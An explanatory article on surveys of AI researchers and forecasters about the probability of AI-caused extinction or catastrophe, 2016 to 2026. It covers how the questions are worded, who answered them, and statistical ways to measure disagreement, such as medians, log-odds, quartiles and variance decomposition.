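# The Spread of Expert Estimates of AI Catastrophe, 2016 to 2026

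## What the surveys ask, and whom

Since 2016, several research groups have asked AI researchers and experienced forecasters to estimate the probability that AI will destroy humanity or do it comparable harm. The longest series comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran with collaborators in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Most reporting on these surveys gives the median, the middle answer when all are ranked by size. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median probability given to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome was 5% in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys.

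Answers vary widely around that figure. In AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), a quarter of respondents answered 0% and almost half answered 10% or more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists public estimates from below 0.01% (Yann LeCun) to 99.9% (Roman Yampolskiy), with Geoffrey Hinton at 10–20% and Yoshua Bengio at 20%. LeCun, Hinton and Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks, so differences in technical understanding are unlikely to explain the gap between them. These estimates are not ESPAI answers, and the people listed do not all mean the same thing by "doom". The list shows how widely informed people can differ, but not how many of them hold each view.

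### A probability for something that happens at most once

Anyone can check a weather forecaster's 5% chances of rain by counting how often it rains on those days, which should be about one in twenty. Human extinction could happen only once, so a 5% estimate of it can't be checked this way. The estimate is a degree of belief, which is usually explained as a bet. Someone who holds it would regard odds of 19 to 1 against extinction as fair, ignoring the fact that nobody could collect if extinction happened. The rules of probability don't require two people to agree, but they do require each person's estimates to be consistent with one another. Someone who gives extinction 5% must give no extinction 95%, and can't give any particular route to extinction more than 5%. A researcher at 0.1% and a colleague at 40% can both meet this requirement, and no single outcome will prove either of them wrong,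 since neither has ruled anything out.

Under Bayes' rule, which sets out how a probability should change with evidence, a probability of exactly zero stays at zero whatever happens. Few people who type 0 into a survey can mean that no evidence would change their answer. Katja Grace, who has led every wave of ESPAI, says in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods that she suspects many answers of 0% and 1% stand for tiny fractions of a percent. She doubts that "5%" also stands for something that small. A person whose real guess was 0.0001%, and who felt bound to whole numbers, would type 0 or 1. And if 5% meant less than 1%, it would be hard to say what the many answers of 10% and 50% meant.

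This seems a good defence of the median but a weaker defence of the spread, because rounding hides differences at the low end that may be large. In log-odds, a scale that treats chances as ratios, the step from 0.01% to 1% is about as long as the step from 1% to 50%.

Each answer already reflects the respondent's own doubt. Disagreement is the distance between different respondents' answers, and the median carries almost no information about it, because the median depends on how many answers lie on either side of it and not on how far away they lie. Suppose five respondents answer 0%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 90%. Their median is 5% and their mean is 23.2%. If the same five answer 4%, 4%, 5%, 6% and 7% a year later, they nearly agree and their mean has fallen to 5.2%, but their median is still 5%.

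The median is even less likely to change when many people give the same round number. If 40 of 100 people answer 0%, 20 answer exactly 5% and 40 answer something higher, the median is 5%. Nine of those at zero could switch to 90% without changing the median, though the mean would rise by about eight points. The mean barely changes when answers rise from 0.01% to 1%. Measuring spread requires other statistics, such as the interquartile range, which is the distance between the 25th and 75th percentile answers.

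### The questions

ESPAI's oldest risk question is about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which the survey defines as existing when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents should ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury. They should also "think feasibility, not adoption", meaning that such machines need only be possible, not in use. Both the definition and the question have stayed the same since AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016).

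That question begins with an instruction: "Assume for the purpose of this question that HLMI will at some point exist." Respondents then divide 100% among five kinds of long-run effect that HLMI could have on humanity, according to how likely they find each one. The middle option is "more or less neutral". On the good side are "on balance good" and "extremely good", for which the survey's example is rapidly growing human flourishing. On the bad side are "on balance bad" and "extremely bad", for which the example is human extinction. On AI Impacts' 2022 form, all five boxes start at zero, with a total underneath.

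The 5% median is for the last of these categories, in which extinction is only an example. Each respondent decides what else is bad enough to count, and AI Impacts concedes that some named other outcomes in their comments.

Partly to find out what people had in mind, AI Impacts added questions about extinction itself in 2022. There are now three, and they share most of their words. Each begins "What probability do you put on" and each has the same outcome: "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". What differs is the cause or the deadline:

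- In the open-ended question, the cause is "future AI advances", with no time limit.
- In the loss-of-control question, the cause is "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", again with no time limit.
- The 100-year question, new in AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), repeats the open-ended one and adds "within the next 100 years".

Anyone who answered all three questions consistently would give the open-ended one a number at least as high as the others, because it covers everything in the other two. But AI Impacts randomly assigned each respondent only one of the three, so no one can check whether any individual would have answered consistently.

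Only the five-category question is conditional on HLMI. The extinction questions contain no such assumption, and a respondent has to weigh the chance that HLMI never arrives, along with the chance that lesser AI does the damage. Writing E for extinction or disempowerment caused by AI, the relation is:

P(E) = P(E | HLMI) × P(HLMI) + P(E | no HLMI) × P(no HLMI)

A respondent might give HLMI a 60% chance of ever existing and a 10% chance of leading to E if it does, and see no danger from anything weaker. They would then answer 6% to the open-ended question. If E is the only outcome they consider extremely bad, they would put 10% in the last category of the five-category question, and the two answers would not conflict. The gap would be wider for a respondent who also counted other outcomes as extremely bad.

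The Forecasting Research Institute has asked experts and superforecasters (people with a strong measured record on short-term forecasting questions) about other outcomes. In its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. That question excludes disempowerment, and its deadline is more than twenty years earlier than that of ESPAI's 100-year question.

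The Forecasting Research Institute's later project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), has asked about catastrophe. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) defines a catastrophe as the death, within five years, of more than 10% of the people alive at the start of that period. With a world population of about eight billion, the threshold is about 800 million deaths. Panellists gave separate estimates for catastrophes from any cause and for those caused by AI, by 2030, 2050 and 2100.

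LEAP's catastrophe forecasts are also conditional, but on the pace of AI progress to 2030 rather than on HLMI. Panellists gave one set of answers for a scenario in which progress is slow and AI remains a capable assistant, and another for one in which progress is rapid and AI can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. Calculating an overall probability would also require each panellist's probabilities for the scenarios, including any between slow and rapid.

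Which futures count toward an estimate depends on these definitions. If a virus engineered with AI kills 15% of humanity in 2060 and the survivors rebuild, that is a catastrophe in LEAP's sense but not extinction, and it is up to the respondent whether it is "extremely bad" in the long run. If by 2080 people live in comfort under machines they can never again overrule, ESPAI's extinction questions plausibly cover the outcome, but XPT's and LEAP's do not, because nobody has died. If everyone dies in 2115, the event falls within the 100 years that ESPAI's respondents considered in 2023 but outside every question that stops at 2100. One person with a settled view of the future could therefore give quite different numbers in different studies, so a gap between two studies does not by itself show that their respondents disagree.

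### The people

| Study | When | Who was asked | How many answered | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI 2016 | May–June 2016 | Authors at two machine-learning conferences, NIPS and ICML, in 2015 | 352 of 1,634 contacted (21%) | Emailed questionnaire, new sample |
| ESPAI 2022 | June–August 2022 | Authors at the same two conferences in 2021 | 738 of about 4,271 contacted (17%) | Emailed questionnaire, new sample |
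| ESPAI 2023 | October 2023 | Authors at six leading AI venues in 2022 | 2,778 of 18,459 reached (15%) | Emailed questionnaire, new sample |
| XPT | 2022 | Superforecasters and specialists in catastrophic risk | 88 superforecasters, 59 experts on AI, nuclear or biological risk, 15 on existential risk in general | Tournament in which participants try to persuade one another |
| LEAP | Since June 2025 | Experts from industry, academia and policy; superforecasters; the public | 339 experts and 60 superforecasters | Monthly surveys of the same people |

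The 2024 wave of ESPAI is missing from the table because AI Impacts had announced its results only as "coming soon".

The survey totals overstate how many people answered any one question, because AI Impacts keeps the survey short by giving each respondent only some of the questions. In 2022, according to Grace and colleagues, 559 people answered the five-category question, 149 the open-ended extinction question and 162 the loss-of-control question. In 2023 the numbers were 2,704, 1,321 and 661, with 655 for the new 100-year question. A sample of 149 can still give a useful median, but statements about its top or bottom tenth are based on only about fifteen people.

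The studies also define experts differently. ESPAI's organisers write to the authors at the chosen venues whose addresses they can find, without judging anyone's standing, which brings in many junior researchers. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) gives a median career length of six years for the first wave. LEAP's organisers picked their panel for prominence. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a search for the people policymakers would be most inclined to consult, including top-cited AI scientists, well-known economists, technical staff at the leading AI companies and influential policy experts.

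The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* gives the number of superforecasters alongside the experts as 60. Most superforecasters earned the title by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in a year of a geopolitical forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency, and the rest earned it on a public forecasting site. Their results are evidence of skill on questions that resolved soon enough to be scored, but nobody has a comparable record on events decades away.

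### New samples and returning ones

ESPAI is a repeated cross-section, meaning that the organisers put the same questions to a new sample each time. Comparing two waves shows how the distribution of answers across the field has changed, but not which individuals changed their answers. If half the field answered 1% and the other half 20% in both waves, the published percentages would be the same whether everyone had kept their answer or the two halves had swapped.

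The distribution of estimates can shift without anyone changing their mind. Newcomers may bring different views into a fast-growing field, or the organisers may widen the invitation, as AI Impacts did in 2023 when it went from two venues to six. Grace and colleagues checked whether the wider invitation mattered and found that respondents who had published at the original two conferences had very similar opinions to the full sample. Turnover within the field is harder to separate from changes of mind.

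A panel survey returns to the same people, so it shows how each person's answer changes. It also measures the average change more precisely than separate samples of the same size, because subtracting each person's old answer from their new one cancels out their habitual optimism or gloom. If the correlation between people's answers in two rounds is r, a panel of n people measures the average change as precisely as two separate samples of n/(1 − r) people each. At a correlation of 0.8, a panel of 300 is as precise as two samples of 1,500 each.

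*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review of the field, adds that this kind of repeated questioning may help distinguish genuine updating from noise and identify which experts respond most appropriately to new evidence. That takes at least three rounds, because a careless answer in one round tends to reverse in the next, while a real change of mind persists.

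Panels also have drawbacks. Members drop out, and those who stay may come to think differently from their colleagues because they make forecasts every month. A fixed panel also misses the views of newcomers to the field, which a fresh sample includes. In 2022, AI Impacts tried to get some of the benefits of both methods. In addition to surveying a new sample, it wrote to everyone who had completed the 2016 survey or a 2019 follow-up by other researchers, and it gave returning participants the questions they had answered before.

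A panel can't show how its members' views on a topic change until its organisers repeat the question. LEAP's members began answering monthly surveys in June 2025 but did not revisit a question from the first wave, on AI's impact on human society by 2040, until the eighth. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes that eighth wave. The catastrophe questions above come from the ninth wave, in May and June 2026, and the answers can't show change until the institute puts the same questions to the same people again.

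## How to measure the spread of probability estimates

Estimates can move apart in percentage points while moving closer together in odds, so whether a field has converged can depend on the measure. Suppose half of a field answers 0.01% and the other half 1%, and some years later half answer 5% and half 20%. The gap between the two halves has grown from about 1 percentage point to 15, while the ratio of their odds has fallen from about 100 to less than 5.

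### Standard deviation and interquartile range

The variance is the average squared distance of the answers from their mean, and the standard deviation is the square root of the variance. For ESPAI's open-ended extinction question in 2023, Grace and colleagues report a mean of 16.2% and a standard deviation of 23 percentage points. A set of probabilities whose standard deviation is larger than its mean must have a long upper tail. In this case, answers can lie at most 16.2 points below the mean but more than 80 points above it.

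The standard deviation is based on squared distances from the mean, which gives high answers a great deal of weight. With a mean of 16.2%, one answer of 90% adds about as much to the variance as 21 answers of 0%. A few high answers can therefore change the standard deviation noticeably, but changes among very low answers hardly affect it or the mean.

The standard error, which often appears on the same graphs, is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of respondents. It measures how precisely a survey estimates the mean. On the open-ended question, it fell from about 1.8 points in 2022 to 0.6 in 2023 because about nine times as many people answered. The standard deviation rose slightly, from 22.1 points to 23, so the shorter error bars did not reflect greater agreement. Grace and colleagues give a similar warning about their graph of HLMI dates, where the 2023 band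 is thinner only because the sample was larger.

The interquartile range (the 75th percentile answer minus the 25th) was 19 points on the same question. Extreme answers can't distort it, but it also doesn't show how extreme they are. If everyone above the 75th percentile moved to 99%, the interquartile range would still be 19 points.

A published width also doesn't show where the range begins. With a median of 5% and a width of 19 percentage points, the 25th percentile must lie between 0% and 5%, and the 75th between 19% and 24%. Quartiles of 1% and 20% differ in odds by a factor of about 25, while quartiles of 0.1% and 19.1% differ by a factor of about 236. Comparing surveys on a log-odds scale therefore requires the quartiles themselves.

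### Shares of respondents, and the gap between mean and median

Many summaries of ESPAI give the share of respondents whose estimates are at least 10%. This figure is easy to understand and shows how many people hold a view that most would find alarming. But it discards most of the detail, because it treats an estimate of 10% the same as one of 90% and differently from one of 9%. Reporting several thresholds gives more information. On the five-category question in 2023, 57.8% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of at least 5%, 38% gave it at least 10%, and about one in ten gave it at least 25%.

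Many people answer in round numbers, so the share answering "at least 10%" can be much larger than the share answering "more than 10%". Grace and colleagues use both phrases for the same results on the three extinction questions, where the shares run from 41.2% to 51.4%. The published medians show that "at least 10%" is correct. Two of the questions have a median of 5%, so at most half of their respondents answered 10% or higher. The 51.4% must therefore come from the third question, on loss of control, whose median is 10%. At most half of its respondents answered above 10%, so the 51.4% must include people who answered exactly 10%.

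The share of respondents answering exactly 0% measures the low end of the spread. In 2022, a quarter of respondents to the five-category question recorded 0%. Some of them may not have rounded down or thought the outcome impossible. The boxes on the AI Impacts form start at zero, so a respondent who fills in only the more likely outcomes records 0% for the rest without typing it.

A mean well above the median shows that the high answers lie further from the median than the low ones. The 2022 answers to that question had a median of 5% and a mean of 14%. This gap measures lopsidedness, not spread. If 40% of a field answered 0%, 20% answered 50% and 40% answered 100%, the mean and the median would both be 50%, even though most of the field would be split between the two extremes.

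Careless answers can also widen the gap between the mean and the median. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* explains that random error near either end of the probability scale pushes the mean, but not the median, towards 50%. A person whose considered view is 1% can err upwards by 20 points but downwards by only one. Some of the gap between the median of 5% and the mean of 14% may therefore be noise, but the two figures alone don't show how much.

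### Percentage points or odds

The odds of an event are p/(1−p), the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds. In base 10, a difference of one unit in log-odds is a tenfold difference in odds.

| Two estimates | Difference in percentage points | Ratio of their odds | Difference in log-odds (base 10) |
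|---|---|---|---|
| 40% and 60% | 20 | 2.25 | 0.35 |
| 10% and 50% | 40 | 9 | 0.95 |
| 1% and 10% | 9 | 11 | 1.04 |
| 0.01% and 1% | 0.99 | 101 | 2.00 |

Two low estimates can be close in percentage points but far apart in odds. An analyst can calculate a standard deviation or an interquartile range in percentage points or log-odds, but disagreements among people with low estimates are easier to see in log-odds.

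The case for log-odds comes from Bayes' rule, under which evidence multiplies the odds. *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (2026) gives an example in which two experts both start at 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. Each sees separate evidence that doubles the odds, so each reports 8 to 1, about 89%. Someone with both pieces of evidence would double the odds twice, to 16 to 1, about 94%. In log-odds, each doubling adds the same amount.

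The choice of scale matters when a whole field receives the same news. Suppose one researcher puts the probability of extinction at 1% and another at 10%, and both accept that a new result multiplies the odds by ten. Their estimates rise to about 9% and 53%. The gap between them grows from 9 percentage points to more than 43, even though they agree about what the result means. The gap in log-odds stays the same. The percentage-point spread can therefore grow because concern has risen across the field, without any new disagreement.

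There is also a good case for measuring the spread in percentage points. If a policy would remove the whole risk, the number of lives it can be expected to save is proportional to the probability. Moving from 40% to 60% raises that number about twenty times as much as moving from 0.01% to 1%. The large distance in log-odds between two tiny probabilities may not matter much to someone deciding how much to spend. It would matter more to someone deciding whether the risk deserves any attention, since many people would ignore a 0.01% chance of extinction but a 1% chance is hard to ignore.

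### Answers of exactly zero

Log-odds are minus infinity at 0% and plus infinity at 100%. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) therefore defines averaging on the log-odds scale only for forecasts that give every outcome a nonzero probability. Without that restriction, a single 0% among a thousand moderate answers would make the average 0%.

Analysts handle answers of 0% in several ways, all of which affect the measured spread. Some drop the zeros, which removes the least worried respondents and usually makes the field look more united than it is. Others replace each zero with a small probability, or with a low percentile of the nonzero answers, such as the fifth. The choice of replacement can determine the result. For example, if two of ten respondents answer 0%, three answer 1%, three answer 10% and two answer 50%, the standard deviation in base-10 log-odds is about 0.8 without the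 zeros. It is 1.0 if the zeros become 0.1% and 2.1 if they become one in a million, and the answers provide no basis for choosing among these figures.

Percentiles are safer because they depend on the order of the answers, and a zero is just the lowest answer. An interquartile range in log-odds is usable as long as clearly fewer than a quarter of respondents answer 0%. In 2022, 25% of the answers to ESPAI's five-category question were zero, so the 25th percentile is at zero or just above it. For data like these, it makes sense to report the share of zeros separately and describe the spread of the remaining answers in log-odds, noting that the zeros are excluded.

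### Splitting the total into individual uncertainty and disagreement

In a group with a mean estimate of 10%, everyone may think the risk is 10%, or people may hold very different views. These cases can be distinguished algebraically. If the event is recorded as 1 when it happens and 0 when it doesn't, the variance of the result for a respondent whose estimate is p is p(1−p). This variance measures the respondent's individual uncertainty. It is zero when the respondent is certain either way and reaches its maximum of 0.25 when the estimate is 50%.

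Let m be the mean of everyone's estimates. Averaging over respondents gives:

average of p(1−p) = m − average of p²

The variance of the estimates is the average of p² minus m², so the average of p² equals m² plus the variance. Substituting this and rearranging gives:

m(1−m) = average of p(1−p) + variance of p

The left side is the total uncertainty of someone who adopts the group's mean as their own estimate. The right side adds individual uncertainty, the average of p(1−p), to disagreement, the variance of p. The equation is a case of the law of total variance. It follows from treating the combined forecast as a mixture distribution, as Wallis (2005) proposed in *Combining Density and Interval Forecasts*. Drawing from this mixture is like choosing a forecaster at random and then drawing an outcome from that person's forecast.

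If everyone answers 10%, each person's uncertainty is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 and the variance is zero, so the total is 0.09, all of it individual uncertainty. If half answer 0% and half answer 20%, the people at 0% have no uncertainty and those at 20% have 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, for an average of 0.08. Every answer is 0.1 from the mean, so the variance is 0.01 and the total is still 0.09.

| Answers, all with a mean of 10% | Individual uncertainty | Disagreement |
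|---|---|---|
| Everyone at 10% | 0.09 | 0 |
| Half at 0%, half at 20% | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Four-fifths at 5%, one-fifth at 30% | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Nine-tenths at 0%, one-tenth at 100% | 0 | 0.09 |

The two middle rows have the same mean, standard deviation and split, even though one shows an evenly divided field and the other shows a broad majority with a worried minority.

Anyone can apply the formula to a published mean and standard deviation. For the open-ended question in 2023, the total variance is 0.162 × 0.838, or about 0.136, and the variance of the estimates is 0.23², or about 0.053. Disagreement therefore makes up about 39% of the total. The same calculation gives 43% for the loss-of-control question and 40% for the 100-year question. Murphy and colleagues applied the law to LEAP's forecasts of quantities, such as the share of working hours that AI will assist, and found the two parts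 about equal. Their result isn't directly comparable with the ESPAI percentages, because a forecaster of a quantity gives a range, which can be wide or narrow whatever its midpoint.

For a yes-or-no event, a person's probability estimate, p, also determines their individual uncertainty, p(1 − p). A researcher who settled on 10% after years of studying the question therefore has the same individual uncertainty, 0.09, as one who picked 10% only because the survey required an answer. The formula doesn't account for how firmly someone holds an estimate or how easily new evidence would change it.

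The split also depends heavily on how high the estimates are. Individual uncertainty is never negative, so the variance can't exceed m(1−m). The standard deviation can therefore be at most about 22 points at a mean of 5%, and about 37 at a mean of 16.2%. If a field becomes less worried, this ceiling falls, and the standard deviation may fall with it even if people's estimates differ by the same ratios as before. Like other measures based on percentage points, the split also gives little weight to differences between very low estimates. When half a group answers 0.01% and half answers 1%, disagreement is only about 0.5% of the total, even though one estimate is a hundred times the other.

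### What economists learned from their own forecasters

Economists faced this problem decades earlier. Most economic forecasters give a single figure for next year's inflation, and several studies had used the scatter of those figures to measure how uncertain inflation was. In *Consensus and Uncertainty in Economic Prediction*, first published in 1987, Zarnowitz and Lambros (1992) pointed out that this was a testable assumption. Forecasters may agree or disagree with one another whether they are confident in their own figures or unsure of them.

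The test used a quarterly survey by the American Statistical Association and the National Bureau of Economic Research, which asked the same people for a single forecast and for a full set of probabilities. The main sample was 80 people who had each answered at least twelve surveys between 1968 and 1981. For inflation, the standard deviation across people's single forecasts averaged 0.54 percentage points, while the standard deviation within each person's own probabilities averaged 0.84. For growth in gross national product, the figures were 0.76 and 0.92. Disagreement between forecasters therefore usually understated their uncertainty, though it exceeded their uncertainty about growth at the longest horizon. Disagreement also fluctuated three to four times as much as the forecasters' own uncertainty did.

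Disagreement and uncertainty moved together only loosely. Zarnowitz and Lambros correlated them over time for growth and inflation at four horizons. Two of the eight correlations were negative, and only one was significant at the 1% level. Pooling the horizons gave clearer positive correlations of 0.71 for growth and 0.53 for inflation, but a one-point rise in disagreement still went with a rise of only about 0.2 points in uncertainty. They suggested that forecasters may give similar forecasts when the outlook is unclear because an error from an unusual forecast is most embarrassing then. They also warned that their samples were small, so the result is stronger evidence that the measures aren't interchangeable than that they are unrelated.

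Kajal Lahiri and Xuguang Sheng gave a more general explanation in *Measuring Forecast Uncertainty by Disagreement* (2010). Part of a forecaster's error is personal, and part comes from shocks that affect all forecasters. Disagreement reflects the personal part. Total uncertainty also includes the variability that forecasters expect from future common shocks, so disagreement is a better substitute for it when conditions are stable and the forecast is short-range. It is less reliable for estimates of what AI will do by 2100, because the period is long and conditions are unstable. Even if researchers all answered 5%, they could all be wrong for the same reason.

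Adding the two parts together can also overstate uncertainty. In *Forecast Uncertainty, Disagreement, and the Linear Pool*, Knüppel and Krüger (2021) studied what happens when analysts average the full probability distributions of several forecasters. If the forecasters judge their own uncertainty correctly on average, the combined distribution is too wide, and the disagreement term makes it wider still. They suggest removing that term. It can't be removed for a yes-or-no event, because a probability of m always has a variance of m(1−m). Their finding still suggests treating the split as a description of a set of answers, not as an estimate of how unsure other people should be.

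Disagreement is an even worse proxy for individual uncertainty in extinction estimates than in inflation forecasts. For a given mean estimate, individual uncertainty and disagreement add up to a fixed total, so more disagreement means less individual uncertainty. If everyone's estimate is 50%, individual uncertainty is 0.25 and disagreement is zero. If half the estimates are 2% and half are 98%, individual uncertainty is about 0.02 and disagreement is about 0.23. A newspaper might report "experts uncertain" in both cases, even though almost nobody in the divided group is uncertain.

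### Choosing a measure for the question

Readers interested in tail risk need to know how many respondents give high estimates and how high those estimates are. The best measures for this are the shares of estimates above several thresholds, along with the 90th percentile if the sample is large enough. The mean is also useful because high estimates raise it, but a few very high estimates can produce the same mean as many moderate ones.

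The 25th and 75th percentiles are the best choice for measuring typical disagreement, meaning how far apart two ordinary members of the field are likely to be. With both quartiles, a reader can calculate the gap in percentage points and in odds. If the gap widens on one scale and narrows on the other, the level of the estimates has changed, and any claim of convergence or divergence should specify the scale.

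Polarisation into camps is the hardest to reduce to a number. Growth in both the share of answers at 0% and the share above 10% or 25% suggests that the middle is emptying, and so does a growing share of disagreement in the total. Neither proves that there are two camps, since the upper group may be scattered from 10% to 99%. The best evidence is a histogram of individual answers in log-odds, with a separate bar for zeros, which requires the raw data.

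## The first survey of machine-learning researchers, 2016 to 2019

In 2012 and 2013, before ESPAI, four groups of experts answered a version of its question about an extremely bad outcome. Müller and Bostrom (2016) reported the results in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. Respondents assumed that HLMI would exist and divided 100% probability among five outcomes for humanity, the worst of which was "Extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". HLMI here meant a machine able to do most human jobs as well as a typical person, which is a weaker machine than ESPAI's.

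| Group | Answered | Mean probability of an extremely bad outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 18% |
| Participants in two 2012 conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 24% |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 6% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 8% |

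The two conference groups gave means two to four times as high as the other two. Müller and Bostrom describe this as a difference between theoretical and technical groups, but they note that the vast majority of attendees at the general-intelligence conferences did technical work. Interest in the subject seems a better explanation, since people who travel to a conference on general intelligence are likely to think it is possible and important. The conference groups also knew the pollsters, who had organised or hosted the events, and answered at a much higher rate.

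The overall mean of 18% therefore depends heavily on the mix of groups. Conference participants supplied 115 of the 170 responses, and without them the mean falls to about 7%. Some sceptics declined to take part, including the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a keynote speaker at the 2011 conference, who refused to answer "such a biased questionnaire". Müller and Bostrom then pressed 28 people who had not responded and got three more replies, too few to show what the rest believed. They published no measure of spread for this question, so the table shows the differences between groups but not the disagreement within them.

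### Who answered in 2016

For the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues selected researchers who had published at the NIPS conference (since renamed NeurIPS) or ICML, rather than people who had attended particular events, and 352 responded. Müller and Bostrom's invitation to the most-cited authors had mentioned Bostrom's forthcoming book on superintelligence. Grace and colleagues left the survey's content and goals out of their own invitation and offered payment. On the survey's opening page, preserved in AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout*, they described a study of "progress in artificial intelligence" and asked for "current best guesses".

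Researchers could not learn that the survey asked about extinction until they had started it. Grace (2017) estimates in *AI hopes and fears in numbers* that three-quarters of those who agreed to take part reached that question. Worried researchers are therefore less likely to have signed up in unusually large numbers, though people with strong views may still have been more willing to finish.

Grace and colleagues also compared respondents with a random sample of researchers who hadn't responded. The respondents averaged 2,741 citations and 8.6 years in the field, against 4,528 citations and 11.1 years for the nonrespondents. Grace and colleagues call such differences small, but the nonrespondents averaged 65% more citations, and the sample skewed junior. Neither citations nor seniority predicted when respondents expected HLMI. The paper doesn't include the same check for their answers about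 risk.

### What they answered

| Long-run impact of HLMI | Median, 2016 | Mean, 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 20% | 27% |
| On balance good | 25% | 30% |
| More or less neutral | 20% | 20% |
| On balance bad | 10% | 14% |
| Extremely bad | 5% | 9% |

The medians add up to only 80% because each was calculated separately, and the person who gave the median answer for one outcome need not have given it for another. The means add up to 100% because each person's answers did. Grace and colleagues printed the medians in their paper. AI Impacts published the means in 2022, as the areas of the five colours in a chart of all the 2016 answers.

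*How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (Grace 2023) charts the responses to the 2022 survey, with one column per respondent, ordered by the probability each gave to the worst outcome, shown in black. Below it, for comparison, is a similar chart for 2016, which is the best public record of the spread in that year. In an earlier version of the 2016 chart, from 2017, Grace gave each of 355 respondents a narrow column, divided it among the five outcomes, and arranged the columns roughly from the most optimistic respondent to the least.

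A chart in this order shows nearly every statistic in the previous section. The median is the height of the black part of the middle column, and the quartiles are the heights of the black parts a quarter of the way in from each end. The mean is the black area as a share of the total area. The columns with no black represent the people who answered 0%.

Only a few of these figures appear in print for 2016. Grace reports that 3% of respondents, or about 11 people, put at least 50% on an extremely bad outcome. She doesn't give the quartiles, the share who answered 0% or the share who answered 10% or more. Measuring them from the image would be risky, because she warns that the software may have distorted the widths of columns or left some out. The median shows that at least half of respondents answered 5% or more, so at most half can have answered 0%.

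The 3% of respondents with the highest estimates, each between 50% and 100%, contributed between 1.5 and 3 of the mean's 9 percentage points. The other 97% must have averaged between about 6% and 8%, which is still above the median, so the long upper tail also included people who answered below 50%.

Grace and colleagues reported quartiles for two related questions. Respondents gave a median probability of 10% that AI would be vastly better than humans at all tasks within two years of high-level machine intelligence, with an interquartile range of 1% to 25%. The odds at those quartiles differ by a factor of 33. For an explosive rise in the rate of technological improvement over the same two years, the median was 20% and the interquartile range was 5% to 50%, a factor of 19 in odds. Both questions are about steps in a common argument for AI risk, so people who disagreed this much about them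 could easily reach different conclusions about extinction.

Respondents were also divided over whether that argument was sound. The survey described a feedback loop in which AI does nearly all research, including research on AI, and technological progress becomes more than ten times faster in under five years. Asked how likely the argument was to be broadly correct, about 26% of respondents chose the lowest of five probability bands (0–20%), 24% the second, 21% the third, 17% the fourth and 12% the highest.

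AI Impacts asked respondents how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would exist. More than half chose "not much", although their forecasts varied enormously. The question didn't cover danger, but the answers suggest that many researchers in 2016 had little idea how widely opinion in their field varied. If so, they can't have adjusted their estimates much in response to one another's.

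### The 2019 survey and its median of 2%

In September and October 2019, a team that included two of the researchers behind the 2016 survey surveyed machine-learning researchers again. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) describes two samples. The team contacted 2,652 authors from the 2018 meetings of the same two conferences, and 524 (20%) responded. It also recontacted the 352 respondents from 2016, and 84 replied. Across both samples, 373 people answered the question about HLMI's impact.

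The median probability researchers gave to an extremely bad outcome was 2%, down from 5% in 2016. Taken at face value, this drop means they thought such an outcome less than half as likely as they had three years earlier. The medians for the other four outcomes, from best to worst, were 20%, 27%, 16% and 10%, all close to the 2016 figures.

But most respondents had answered using a different definition of HLMI from the one used in 2016. The new sample read that HLMI would exist when machines could collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them in 2019. The 2016 definition required machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The newer definition is easier to meet, which could have lowered estimates of the risk because a less capable machine seems less likely to wipe out humanity. It could also have raised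 them, because HLMI would arrive sooner and leave less time to prepare.

Small changes in wording can greatly change the answers to this kind of question. In 2016, AI Impacts asked some respondents about the automation of every occupation and others about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Machines that can do every task can also do every job, so full automation should be at least as likely as HLMI by any given date. Yet the median probability within 20 years was 10% for HLMI and 0.01% for full automation.

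Zhang and colleagues looked for an effect of the new definition. They assigned the five outcomes values from +2 for extremely good to −2 for extremely bad, then averaged these values for each person, weighted by the probabilities that person gave. Those who read the 2016 definition scored about 0.48 and those who read the new one 0.63, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.14). The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the wording, because only people who had taken part in 2016 read the old definition. A difference between them and the new sample could have hidden or imitated an effect of the definition.

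The returning respondents are a better comparison because they saw the same definition twice. Markus Anderljung, one of Zhang's co-authors, made this point in the comments on *2022 AI expert survey results* (Stein-Perlman, 2022), after AI Impacts had warned that much of the 2019 data was not directly comparable with its own. Stein-Perlman agreed that the matched answers were comparable but said some of the others might not be.

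Sixty-eight people answered the impact question in both years. Their average score fell by 0.006, with a standard error of 0.092, so there is no sign that they became more or less optimistic overall. However, they could have become noticeably more or less worried about extinction without the test detecting it. If everyone had moved three percentage points from "extremely bad" to "on balance bad", the average would have risen by 0.03, a third of the standard error. Even moving those points to "extremely good" would have raised it by only 0.12.

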